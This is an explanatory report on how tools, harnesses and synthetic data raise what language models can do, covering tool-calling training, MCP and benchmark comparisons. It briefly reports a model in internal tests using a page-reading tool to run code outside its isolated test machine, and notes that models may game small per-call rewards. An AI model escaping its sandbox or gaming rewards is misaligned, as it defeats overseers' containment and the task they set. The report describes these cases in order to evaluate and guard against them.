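# How tools and synthetic data raise what language models can do, and what this means for testing and controlling them

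## What are tools and synthetic data, and how do they change what a model can do?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. After its main training, developers now routinely extend what it can do in two ways. They give it tools, which are connections to other software, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Or they train it further on synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote, rewrote or selected. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gains in capability since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from training after the main stage and from extra computing while the model is in use, and less from making models larger.

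### Weights, training and scores

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. This is called next-token prediction. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. A large model has billions of them. Using a model does not change its weights, so anything specific to one conversation has to fit into the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. For example, the company filings in FinanceBench, a set of questions about public companies' reports, average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026). A window of 128,000 tokens would hold one filing of average length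 and little else.

Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model mispredicts the next token. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of specialised chips. Post-training is all the training that follows, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model worked examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

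Researchers measure what the resulting system can do with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks solved or marks earned. The choice of rule can change the score a good deal. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models through 274 work tasks, and 51% of the attempts earned at least four fifths of the marks, but only 26% earned all of them.

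Writers also state changes in a score in two ways, and they do not always make clear which they mean. A rise from 17.8% to 24.6% is a gain of 6.8 percentage points, or 38% of the original score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* credits better software around the model with "an almost 40% increase" in average success rate on a programming benchmark. If the rate started at, say, 40%, that could mean a rise to about 56% or to about 80%.

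### The model and the software around it

A bare model is a trained model that receives a prompt and returns text, with nothing attached. Someone who downloads a model to a laptop, disconnects from the internet and asks it for a poem is using a bare model. Most people use models as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

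A tool is a program that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format, which other software then carries out. Currency converters and web search can both be tools. The harness is the program that gives the model its instructions, runs the tools, keeps notes, feeds the results back and decides when to stop. Claude Code, which programmers use to edit software with Anthropic's models, is a harness. Many researchers call much the same thing a "scaffold". Harnesses vary widely in size. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses. One had about 100 lines and a single tool, while Claude Code had 43 tools.

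They define an agent as a model plus a harness. In ordinary use the word also implies taking many steps towards a goal, as when someone asks for the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday and the software looks up timetables, compares fares and fills in the booking form. A configuration is a particular combination of model, harness, tools and limits on time or text. Switching off web search in a chat app therefore changes the configuration, even though the model stays the same.

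Synthetic data is machine-written text used to train a model. Practice sentences that a model writes for a language class become synthetic data only if a developer trains a model on them. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, a shop might collect a large model's replies to customers' emails and train a small, cheap model on them until it answers in the same way. Some researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a capable teacher, it is better suited to passing on existing abilities than to improving the best models.

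The main difference between tools and synthetic data is that only training on synthetic data changes the model's weights. If an operator connects a search engine and later disconnects it, the model is the same as before. The search results were only text in the context window, and they are lost when the conversation ends unless the harness saves them. The effects of training are present in every copy of the trained model, whatever harness is built around it. To undo them, a developer has to return to an earlier copy or train again.

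Developers often combine the two, because much synthetic data is made to teach models to use tools. For example, *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes about 7,000 synthetic records of web research, each with about twelve tool calls, that were used to post-train the model Nemotron 3 Super.

### One question about a company's accounts

Suppose someone asks how much a company's operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) rose or fell in its latest financial year.

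A model without tools has only the question and its weights. If the company published its accounts after the developer collected the training text, the weights don't contain the figures. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Reasoning towards Multi-Step Multi-Source Search in Large Language Models*, Shi and Shen (2025) attribute this to the training text being static, so that it goes out of date. The model may well produce an answer anyway, because a believable margin is a likely continuation of the question.

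With search and code, the model writes a query, and the harness runs it and puts the results into the context window. The model then picks out revenue and operating profit for two years and has a program do the division. Say profit was 54 million on revenue of 360 million, and a year later 50 million on 400 million. The margin fell 2.5 percentage points, from 15.0% to 12.5%. Each step can fail. *FinNextAssist* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows one system that took a wrong revenue figure from a web page and another that computed a ratio without first converting the currencies.

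Li and colleagues also measured what search adds to work of this kind. They used *FinDeepResearch* (2025), a benchmark in which systems write analyses of 64 listed companies in eight markets, and compared eight models with and without search. These are the scores, out of 100, for the part on financial performance, which covers financial statements and key ratios:

| Model | Without search | With search | Change in points | Factor |
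|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8 | 53.9 | +41.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.0 | 47.6 | +24.6 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 23.3 | +10.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 | 24.2 | +9.0 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 13.1 | 14.1 | +1.0 | 1.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 12.5 | 13.2 | +0.7 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 19.2 | 19.3 | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 14.6 | 12.7 | −1.9 | 0.9 |

Four of the eight models gained almost nothing from search or did worse with it. Li and colleagues suggest that unorganized search results can add as much noise as signal. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may handle them better.

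Their own system, FinNextAssist, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Besides search, it uses official filings, market data, ready-made calculators for arithmetic, and two small helper models, one that reads financial tables and one that aligns prices, news and filings by time. It scored 77.0 on the same part of the benchmark.

In the third case, the developer has also trained the model on synthetic examples of such work before anyone asks the question. *Mint-Agent* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from real filings. Software extracts facts from a filing, each with its company, period, unit and exact place in the document, and a model turns some of them into a question with a worked solution. The developers keep the question only if the extracted facts support every step, a recalculation gives the same answer, and no other answer fits. Two other models then write their own solutions, and the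 developers train on the best of the correct ones before applying reinforcement learning. The larger of the two finished models correctly answered 76% of 50 public questions about company filings, compared with 72% for its best competitor. It is hard to say how much the training contributed to that result, because the comparison leaves out the original models, before this training.

A harness can also raise a model's scores on financial research without further training. In *FinanceHarness*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) ran an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, in a harness built for finance. The model's score on analysts' research questions rose from 25.3% to 32.4%. A developer who changes the harness and the training together therefore cannot credit the whole gain to the training.

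### Why "multiplier" is a claim to test

The effect of tools and synthetic data on capability appears to depend on the model. In the last column of the table, the same addition multiplied one model's score by four and slightly reduced another's, so a factor measured on one model cannot be assumed to apply to others.

How much search helps also depends on the task. On the part of the benchmark about market performance, search raised GPT-5's score only from 12.6 to 13.2, and on three mostly descriptive parts its scores fell by between 3.5 and 7.5 points. In *FinDeepForecast* (2026), which covers nearly 1,400 forecasting tasks, removing search lowered GPT-5's score by 11.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 14.2. GPT-5 therefore gained less from search than Gemini 2.5 Pro did on forecasts, though it gained over four times as much on financial performance.

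The effect of an addition also depends on what else is in the system. Plain search lowered DeepSeek-v3.2's overall score on the company analyses by 3.2 points. Yet when Li and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with that model inside FinNextAssist, the system scored 47.1 overall, only 1.4 points below the original. Additions also affect one another. On questions that call for calculation, the helper for tables alone raised the score by 6.1 points and the other helper alone raised it by 11.4. Together they raised it by 20.0 points, more than the 17.5 expected from adding the separate gains. Two additions that fix the same weakness could instead produce less than the sum of their separate gains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* puts such gains into a common unit, the extra training compute needed for the same improvement, but the gains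 still vary from one system to another.

### What a score belongs to

A benchmark score measures a model in a particular configuration, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 can have the three correct scores for financial performance given above: 13.0 on its own, 23.3 with search and 77.0 inside FinNextAssist. People tend to read a score as a fact about the model alone, partly because the model's name is often the only one printed beside it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects to this habit and cites Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of a programming benchmark's tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that every benchmark report identify the harness configuration along with the model.

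This misreading can do harm whether it leads people to overestimate or underestimate the model. A bank that buys access because of the 77.0 score will be disappointed unless it also builds the databases, calculators and helpers. A safety tester who sees the 13.0 score and concludes that the model cannot analyse accounts will be wrong once a customer connects it to the filings.

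## How does a language model use a tool, and how is it trained to?

When a language model uses a tool, the model writes a request and the harness carries it out. This basic cycle has stayed much the same since 2021, but the way models learn it has changed. The first systems imitated human demonstrations, later ones followed a few examples in the prompt, and developers now let models practise with real tools during reinforcement learning.

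### One call, step by step

Suppose a user asks for 23,487 × 6,912, and the harness offers the model a tool that runs Python code.

Before the model processes the question, the harness puts a description of the tool into the context window. The description includes the tool's name, such as run_python, a sentence on what it does, and the inputs it accepts, which in this case are a single piece of text called "code". The harness also adds instructions for writing a call. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, prints the instructions for those models. The model has to open a block with a special marker, name the tool, and then give each input's name and value and state whether the value is text or another type of data.

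The model then continues the text as usual. If its training has worked, a likely continuation is a call to run_python with the code print(23487 * 6912). This call is only text, and the code has not run yet.

The harness checks the model's output for the marker. When it finds a complete call, it pauses the model, runs the code in an ordinary Python interpreter and adds the output, 162342144, to the context window, labelled as a tool result. Then it starts the model again. The model can now copy the correct product from its context, which is much easier than working it out, and it writes that the answer is 162,342,144. This reply contains no call, which most harnesses treat as the end of the job, so the user gets the answer.

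In a longer task, the model repeats the cycle, using each result to decide on the next call. Recent models also write out some reasoning as they work. *GLM-5* (2026) describes another Chinese open-weight model, which reasons before every reply and tool call. In programming sessions, it also keeps its earlier reasoning in the context so that it doesn't have to redo it.

Because every call passes through the harness, the harness can also block a call, request the user's approval first, or run the code on an isolated machine where it can do little damage.

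### Why tools help

The multiplication shows the simplest benefit, exact computation. Without Python, the model has to predict the digits of the product. It can improve its chances by writing out the parts (23,487 × 6,000 = 140,922,000, × 900 = 21,138,300 and × 12 = 281,844) and adding them up, but one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters by replacing a number in each of a set of school maths problems with a random number of up to seven digits. When the model Codex reasoned in words, the share it solved fell from 65.6% with the original numbers to 23.1% with the new ones. When it wrote a program for Python to run, the share fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%. They also compared the model's written reasoning on 25 problems with and without the large numbers. In 16 of them it was nearly identical, so the model had mostly understood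 the problem but got the arithmetic wrong. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter also runs programs whose logic is wrong, so a model that misreads the question can still get the wrong answer from a correct calculation.

Tools also supply information missing from the weights, such as the company accounts discussed earlier, the user's own files or today's date.

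Tools also give a model memory outside its context window. The model can write notes to a file and open them again hours later, or let the tool keep the records. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, gives the example of a shopping basket. The shop's server stores the contents and returns a short identifier, and the model only has to repeat that identifier in later calls.

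Finally, tools give feedback that lets a model correct itself, which matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Over 100 steps it is about 37%. If error messages and tests let the model find and fix nine out of ten mistakes, the failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success over 50 steps rises to about 95%.

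Real mistakes are rarely independent, since an early misunderstanding can spoil every later step. Feedback also helps only with mistakes that are visible in the tool's output. Python reports an error if the model misspells a command, but if the model types 6,921 instead of 6,912, Python returns a wrong result without an error.

### From demonstrations to prompts

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the question and the current page, and had to reply with one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Each step began with a fresh context. The software saved the quoted passages separately and returned them to the model when it had to write the answer, an early case of memory outside the context window.

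GPT-3 couldn't write commands in the right format, so the researchers recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of the system wrote 64 answers to each question, and the second model picked one. People preferred the chosen answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, with the second model's predictions as the reward, but it helped less than picking the best of 64 answers and added little when combined with it.

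All this took a lot of human work for a single tool. Two papers from late 2022 relied on the prompt instead of training. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave Google's PaLM a few worked examples in which a person alternated between a thought, an action and an observation. For example, the thought might be that they need to find the year a magazine was founded. The action is then a search for the magazine, and the observation is the text that comes back. For factual questions, the model had three actions: fetch the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

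With the tool, the model correctly answered 27.4% of questions that combine facts from several articles, slightly fewer than the 29.4% it managed by reasoning alone. Among the failures the researchers examined, the share caused by invented facts or reasoning fell from 56% without the tool to zero with it. But the share caused by faulty reasoning rose from 16% to 47%, partly because the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of the failures with the tool came from searches that found nothing useful.

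*ReAct* also reported large gains in a text-based game about household chores. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the performance there to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, not to mixing thoughts with actions. It also found that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt the results. These findings are a good reason to doubt the original explanation for the gains, but Barbaste and colleagues describe the loop as the basis of most current agents.

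The other paper, *PAL*, used a method called program-aided prompting. Its prompts contained a few maths problems solved in code, with variable names such as money_left that tied each line to the question. The prompts left out the final answers, so the model learned from the examples to write a program and let Python compute the result. Gao and colleagues ran each program once, after the model had finished, so the model could not read an error message and try again.

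### Toolformer: letting the model choose its own examples

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to teach a model when a tool is useful without thousands of demonstrations. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. The method adds tool calls to ordinary web text, keeps those that make the text easier to predict, and trains the model on the result.

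The method starts with a prompt for each tool, with a few example calls. Given that prompt and a text, the model computes the probability that a call would start at each position in the text. The method keeps positions where this probability exceeds a threshold, up to a maximum number, and has the model write several candidate calls at each. Software then runs all the calls and records their results.

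Next comes the filter. For a call at position i, the method measures how badly the model predicts the following tokens when some extra text z precedes the passage:

L(z) = −Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed over j = i, …, n

This is the loss, and lower is better. The weights w shrink with distance and reach zero after five tokens, so a call has to help with the words right after it. The method computes the loss three times, with z as the call and its result, as the call alone, and as nothing at all:

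L⁺ = L(call and result)

L⁻ = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(call without result)

It keeps the call only if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold chosen for each tool.

In one example from the paper, a sentence states that out of 1,400 participants, 400, or 29%, passed a test. The candidate call, just before "29%", divides 400 by 1,400 and returns 0.29. To keep the sums simple, suppose that only the token "29" counts, and that the model gives it a probability of 5% with no call, 6% with the call alone and 80% with the call and its result. Using natural logarithms, the losses are 3.00, 2.81 and 0.22. L⁻ is 2.81, which is 2.59 more than the loss with the result, so the call passes a threshold of 1. The comparison includes the call alone because a call can be a hint by itself. For example, a question about the length of the Nile makes a number of kilometres more likely even without an answer.

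The researchers inserted the tool calls they had kept, along with the results, into the texts and trained GPT-J on them with ordinary next-token prediction. When the trained model writes the symbol that comes before a result, software pauses it, runs the tool, inserts the output and lets the model continue. With the calculator, the model solved more than twice as many maths problems as it did with tool calls switched off.

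The filter lets some useless calls through, because a call can help predict the next few words of a web page without helping to finish a task. For a text containing the phrase "fast train to success", a search that returned facts about a song called "Fast Train" still lowered the loss by 0.92. Useful calls could also be rare. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand for the calculator. Because the method samples each call independently, the training data contains no examples of one tool's output being used as another's input, so Toolformer couldn't look up two figures and then divide them.

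### Reinforcement learning with tools in the loop

Current methods use reinforcement learning to reward the model directly for completing tasks. The tasks have checkable answers, and the model attempts them in a harness with working tools. The reward is often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

*GLM-5* and *DeepSeek-V4* both describe training based on an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward R with the rest of the group:

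advantage = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

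Tasks therefore have to be hard but possible. For mathematics and science, GLM-5's developers chose problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could. To train the model with tools, they reused the harder problems and added new questions written to require a tool. For longer tasks, they built more than 10,000 software engineering environments, as well as command-line tasks and searches that take several steps. DeepSeek's developers trained specialist models for different domains, then distilled them into one.

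Training has to treat text from tools differently from text the model writes. In the multiplication example, an attempt contains the model's reasoning, its call, Python's output and the final answer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, the loss usually covers the reasoning, the call and the answer, and leaves out whatever a tool or a search returned. Developers call this loss masking. Python's output, 162342144, stays in the context and affects what the model writes next, but training doesn't reward or penalize the model for that output.

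Without the mask, training on a successful attempt would also teach the model to produce the tool's output. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), which trains a model from the Chinese Qwen3.5 family to search, warns that the model would learn to predict retrieved text that it never chose. In a search task, that text can be much longer than what the model wrote. In earlier work, Yao, Zhao and colleagues did train smaller models to reproduce the observations in successful *ReAct* attempts, along with the thoughts and actions.

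Masking has a second use in supervised fine-tuning. GLM-5's developers keep the mistaken steps in their example attempts but exclude them from the loss. The model therefore learns to write the correction that follows a mistake, but not the mistake itself.

Rewarding only the outcome lets the model find its own way of using the tools, but it doesn't separate useful calls from pointless ones. If a successful attempt has 40 calls and ten are pointless, those ten get the same credit as the rest. *MATCH* (2026) describes methods that give partial credit for the right tool name and inputs, and others that penalise unnecessary calls. *SEARL* (2026) adds a reward for each call that runs successfully and returns valid output. A model may learn to collect these smaller rewards without finishing the task, and *ReTool-Video* (2026) keeps such rewards small so that the final answer matters most.

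Another approach takes less compute because it never runs the tools. *SpaceTools* (2025) uses it as a baseline, in which the model gets a reward only when its call exactly matches one in a recorded solution by Claude. The call 6912 * 23487 would count as wrong if the recording had 23487 * 6912. The model also can't learn from the results of its own calls, because it never sees them.

Practice with real tools also matters because, according to *MATCH*, models that only imitate recorded tool use handle unfamiliar tools poorly, and users now connect models to many such tools.

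### A common plug for tools

Each tool once needed a separate connection to each harness, so 8 harnesses and 50 tools could require 400 pieces of connecting software. If they all follow one standard, each harness and each tool needs only one piece, for a total of 58.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the most prominent standard of this kind. Whoever offers a tool runs a program called a server, which might give access to a calendar, a customer database or a weather service. The harness requests the server's list of tools and puts each tool's name, description and accepted inputs into the context window. The cycle is then the same as in the multiplication example, with the harness passing the model's call to the server and putting the reply into the context. The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), already had this design of listing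 tools and then calling them.

If a call fails, for example because a date is in the wrong format, the server returns an explanation as an ordinary result so that the model can fix the date and try again.

MCP lets anyone add a tool after a model's release because the model learns about the tool from its context. If the harness accepts outside servers, a hospital can write a server for checking bed availability, give it a clear description, and connect it the same afternoon without retraining the model or asking its developer. How well the model uses the tool depends on the description and on how far the model's training carries over to unfamiliar tools.

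Many people have done this. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 servers in Claude's own directory, and eight of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined support the protocol. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the current version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building with the protocol. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so this figure is a poor measure of the number of users.

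The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it leaves each application to provide a way to do so. It also tells harnesses not to trust a server's notes about how a tool behaves unless they trust the server. A server's list of tools can change, so a model can gain a new tool even when neither its developer nor the maker of the harness has released an update.

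## How much do tools add when the model stays the same?

The most direct way to measure what tools add is to give a model the same test with and without them. Recent results range from no gain to a doubled score. Much of this variation comes from the task, since tools help much more when the model can use them to look up, compute or check the answer.

### The same test, with and without tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives both scores for five tests. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors in November, so these scores are slightly behind the best models. All are out of 100:

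| Test | Model | Tools allowed | Without tools | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Fable 5.1 | Running code, cropping images | 42.6 | 86.2 | +43.6 |
| BenchCAD | Fable 5.1 | Running code, cropping images | 43.7 | 84.3 | +40.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fable 5.1 | Web search, opening web pages, running code | 60.9 | 65.0 | +4.1 |
| ArXivMath | Mythos 5.1 | Not specified | 91.3 | 93.9 | +2.6 |
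| GDP.pdf | Fable 5.1 | Running code, cropping images | 85.4 | 85.1 | −0.3 |

The two large gains are on visual tasks where the model can measure or check something. In Chartography, the model has to read values from specialized charts, such as contour maps and wind roses. With tools, it can enlarge part of a chart or analyse the image in code. In BenchCAD, the model has to write a program that draws an industrial part shown in pictures. The score is the volume that the model's part shares with the real one, as a percentage of the volume the two cover together. The model needs tools to run its program, see the resulting shape and correct it.

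GDP.pdf consists of 100 professional tasks based on documents such as dosage tables and company filings. Tools made almost no difference on these tasks, probably because the model already has the document and mostly has to read it carefully. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions designed to be hard even for specialists and hard to answer with a quick search, so a small gain from search is partly a result of that design.

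The gain on ArXivMath, a set of 49 questions from recent mathematics papers, is also small, but in this case because the model had little room to improve. It attempted each question four times, and tools cut the number of failures from 17 to 12 out of 196. That is a 29% reduction, compared with about 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, but a difference of five attempts could easily be chance.

Unlike these tests, the company analyses discussed earlier depend mainly on looking things up. Search helped GPT-5 with the financial figures in those analyses but not with description. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar split within a single task, designing plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. With web search and biology software, models released up to October 2025 could find the sequences they needed, even when the instructions didn't name them, but they struggled to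 put the sequences together in the right order.

Anthropic also ran two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, on the same tests. On charts, the three models' scores ranged from 29.6 to 42.6 without tools, but only from 83.0 to 86.2 with them. On BenchCAD, Opus 5 and Fable 5 were almost level without tools, at 36.6 and 37.6, but with tools Opus 5 scored 82.1 and Fable 5 only 67.5. Testing the models only without tools would have exaggerated their differences on charts and missed the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 on BenchCAD.

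On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added 7.0 points for Opus 5, 6.0 for Fable 5 and 4.1 for Fable 5.1. The models that scored higher without tools gained less from them, perhaps because they knew more and had less to look up. But three models from one developer are too few to establish a trend, and the gains on BenchCAD don't follow this pattern.

### Which comparisons are clean?

A clean comparison also gives the model the same token budget in both runs, since a longer attempt can raise a score by itself. Anthropic capped both runs of Humanity's Last Exam at one million tokens per question. *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web page of notes on the older Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The run with tools could use up to three million tokens, and the notes list no limit for the run without them, so some of the 7.9-point gain may come from the extra tokens.

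On the chart and BenchCAD tests, Anthropic set the model's reasoning effort to the maximum in both runs, but the runs may still have used different numbers of tokens. Extra tokens are unlikely to explain the gain on charts, because Anthropic found that working on the image with code could be much more cost-effective than reasoning alone. In the GDP.pdf run without tools, Anthropic had to cut some documents short to fit a size limit. If anything, that should have favoured the run with tools, which still scored no higher.

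A tool can also add abilities that its name doesn't suggest. In Anthropic's internal tests, a model that could make up its own web addresses was able to use a tool for reading web pages to send code to public websites that would run it. This let the model run code outside the test's isolated machine. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic therefore let the model open only addresses that had already appeared in its search results or on pages it had visited.

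### Could the model get there by thinking for longer?

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer two mathematical arguments that tools do more than save time. A model without tools can do long calculations in words, but they argue that some solutions are still out of its practical reach.

The first argument concerns the solutions a model can reach, meaning those it writes with a probability of at least ε, some small number. A solution is the whole text from the question to the answer, including any tool results. Lin and Xu claim that, for some problems and some value of ε, a model with a tool can reach every solution it could reach without the tool, as well as others.

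To find such a problem, they imagine a random oracle, an idealized function that assigns a random string of m bits to each input. Solving the problem requires the function's output. A model with the right tool can call the function, but the same model without it has to guess, so:

P(solution without the tool) = P(solution with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

If the string has 20 bits and the model writes the solution half the time with the tool, it does so about once in two million attempts without the tool.

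This argument has two limits. Real functions are not random oracles, and a model could in principle work through the steps of a real one in words. Also, the claim that the model loses nothing depends on its always being able to ignore the tool. But a model trained to use Python may rarely ignore it, so its chance of writing some text-only solutions could fall below ε.

The second argument is about working through the steps in words. Lin and Xu count two solutions as the same strategy if they use the same algorithm. A strategy is feasible if the model has any chance of carrying it out within a token budget B, which must cover the question, the model's text and the tool's output.

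Suppose a model's strategy is to check every whole number up to N. A program that does this takes a few dozen tokens to write, however large N is. Without the tool, the model has to write out each check, so the number of tokens grows in proportion to N. At ten tokens per number, checking ten million numbers would take 100 million tokens, or 100 times Anthropic's limit for Humanity's Last Exam. For any token limit, the strategy is feasible only with the tool once N is large enough.

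The theorem doesn't show that the model needs that strategy. A program can add the whole numbers from 1 to 10 million one by one, but a model without tools can use the formula N(N + 1)/2 and get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. The theorem also doesn't account for running time. A program that tries every possible 256-bit password is short, so the strategy counts as feasible, although the program would never finish. And because any chance of success is enough, the theorem doesn't predict how often a model will choose a good strategy or write a correct program. It also assumes that a tool always returns the same output for the same input. Python mostly does this, but web search doesn't, and Lin and Xu extend their argument to other tools only informally.

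They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with reinforcement learning to use Python, and compared it with the original model working in text alone. Each model had 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, only the model with Python solved about 79 of the problems (15.4%), and only the original solved about nine (1.8%).

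Both models had the same token limit, but the training had changed the weights, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the tool. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version, which would seem a fairer comparison, but the original may have been harder to beat. In earlier research they cite, reinforcement learning on text improved a model's first attempts but left it behind the original when both had many attempts. A single success in 256 attempts is also of limited use to someone who asks once and can't tell which answer is right.

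Python helped with more than calculation. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far a standard algorithm could solve each problem. The gain was largest on the problems rated highest, but it was still about 9% on the most abstract ones. In one solution, the model found √3 as a likely answer from a simple case, tested it on other cases in Python, and then moved on to an algebraic proof. Python can therefore help with a problem it can't solve directly, by showing whether an idea is worth pursuing.

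### When tools get in the way

Using a tool more doesn't always improve a model's answers. In a further experiment, Lin and Xu changed the training to favour running code early. The model's average rose from 1.3 rounds of code per problem to 3.3, and it wrote its first code after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. On one hard problem, the typical number of code calls rose from 2 to 13. The model's accuracy on a set of competition problems stayed the same, within the margin of error.

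Tools can also mislead a model. One of the financial systems described earlier took a wrong revenue figure from a web page, and a model that relies on such a result can get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right on its own. With search, it gets 20 of the other 30 right but now gets 8 of the original 70 wrong. Its score rises to 82, which doesn't show the 8 new errors. Most published comparisons give only this net change, so Lin and Xu's separate counts of problems gained and lost are useful.

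When a collection of tools is large, the model or its harness also has to find the right ones. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a setting that resembles a large company where each department maintains its own software. Many tools overlap, some have incomplete or outdated descriptions, and the collection changes through six versions. An agent talks to a simulated user and has to make the right changes in a database. The best system, OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.5, completed 42.3% of the tasks.

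That system loaded about 90% of the tools it needed, but only about 20% of the tools it loaded were needed. For a task that requires ten tools, it would load roughly 45, including nine of the ten. Successful attempts also contained many unnecessary calls. On average, the shortest known sequence of calls was 73% as long as the one GPT-5.5 used on its own and 41% as long as the one DeepSeek-V4-Pro used.

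To find out what was holding agents back, Qiao and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model and changed the tools available to it. They first limited the search for tools to the right department, then to tools that belonged to the task in any of the six versions, and finally to the relevant tools in the current version. The success rate rose each time. Also giving the model the correct sequence of calls added almost nothing.

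Qiao and colleagues conclude that planning is a smaller obstacle than choosing tools and using them correctly. But the experiment may understate how hard planning is. A list of only the relevant tools already reveals much of the plan, so also giving the model the correct sequence helps less. Nobody running a real system could supply such a list without already knowing the solution.

Adding tools can even make an agent fail at tasks it could do before. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests this with 802 tasks in 17 sequences. Over several stages, the harness gains more tools, more skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs) or more specialist agents that the main agent can delegate to. Nothing is removed and the model's weights don't change, but agents still got worse at earlier tasks. The largest drop was 34.7%, after specialist agents were added. That figure is a poor guide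 to the usual loss, but it is a reason to rerun old tests after connecting a new tool.

Salesforce Research suggests a different cause for each kind of addition. More tools give the agent more actions to choose from, skills help only if the agent finds and uses them, and specialist agents add the work of delegating and coordinating.

Loading tools only when a task needs them may avoid part of the problem. Qiao and colleagues built a model-run manager that picks a small set of tools at the start. Letting it search for more as gaps appeared during the task raised the success rate by 8.65 percentage points.

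## How much does the software around the model matter?

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of harness changes a model's score. Some have seen the score move by more than 25 percentage points when they swapped only the harness. Others have found that swapping the harness changes the results about as much as rerunning the same one. Much of the disagreement comes from which harnesses they compared. In programming, where most of the evidence comes from, good harnesses usually score within a few points of each other. The largest gaps tend to occur when a harness lacks something that the model or the task needs.

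### What a harness decides

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a programming harness into a control loop, a set of tools and context window management. Each part involves many choices.

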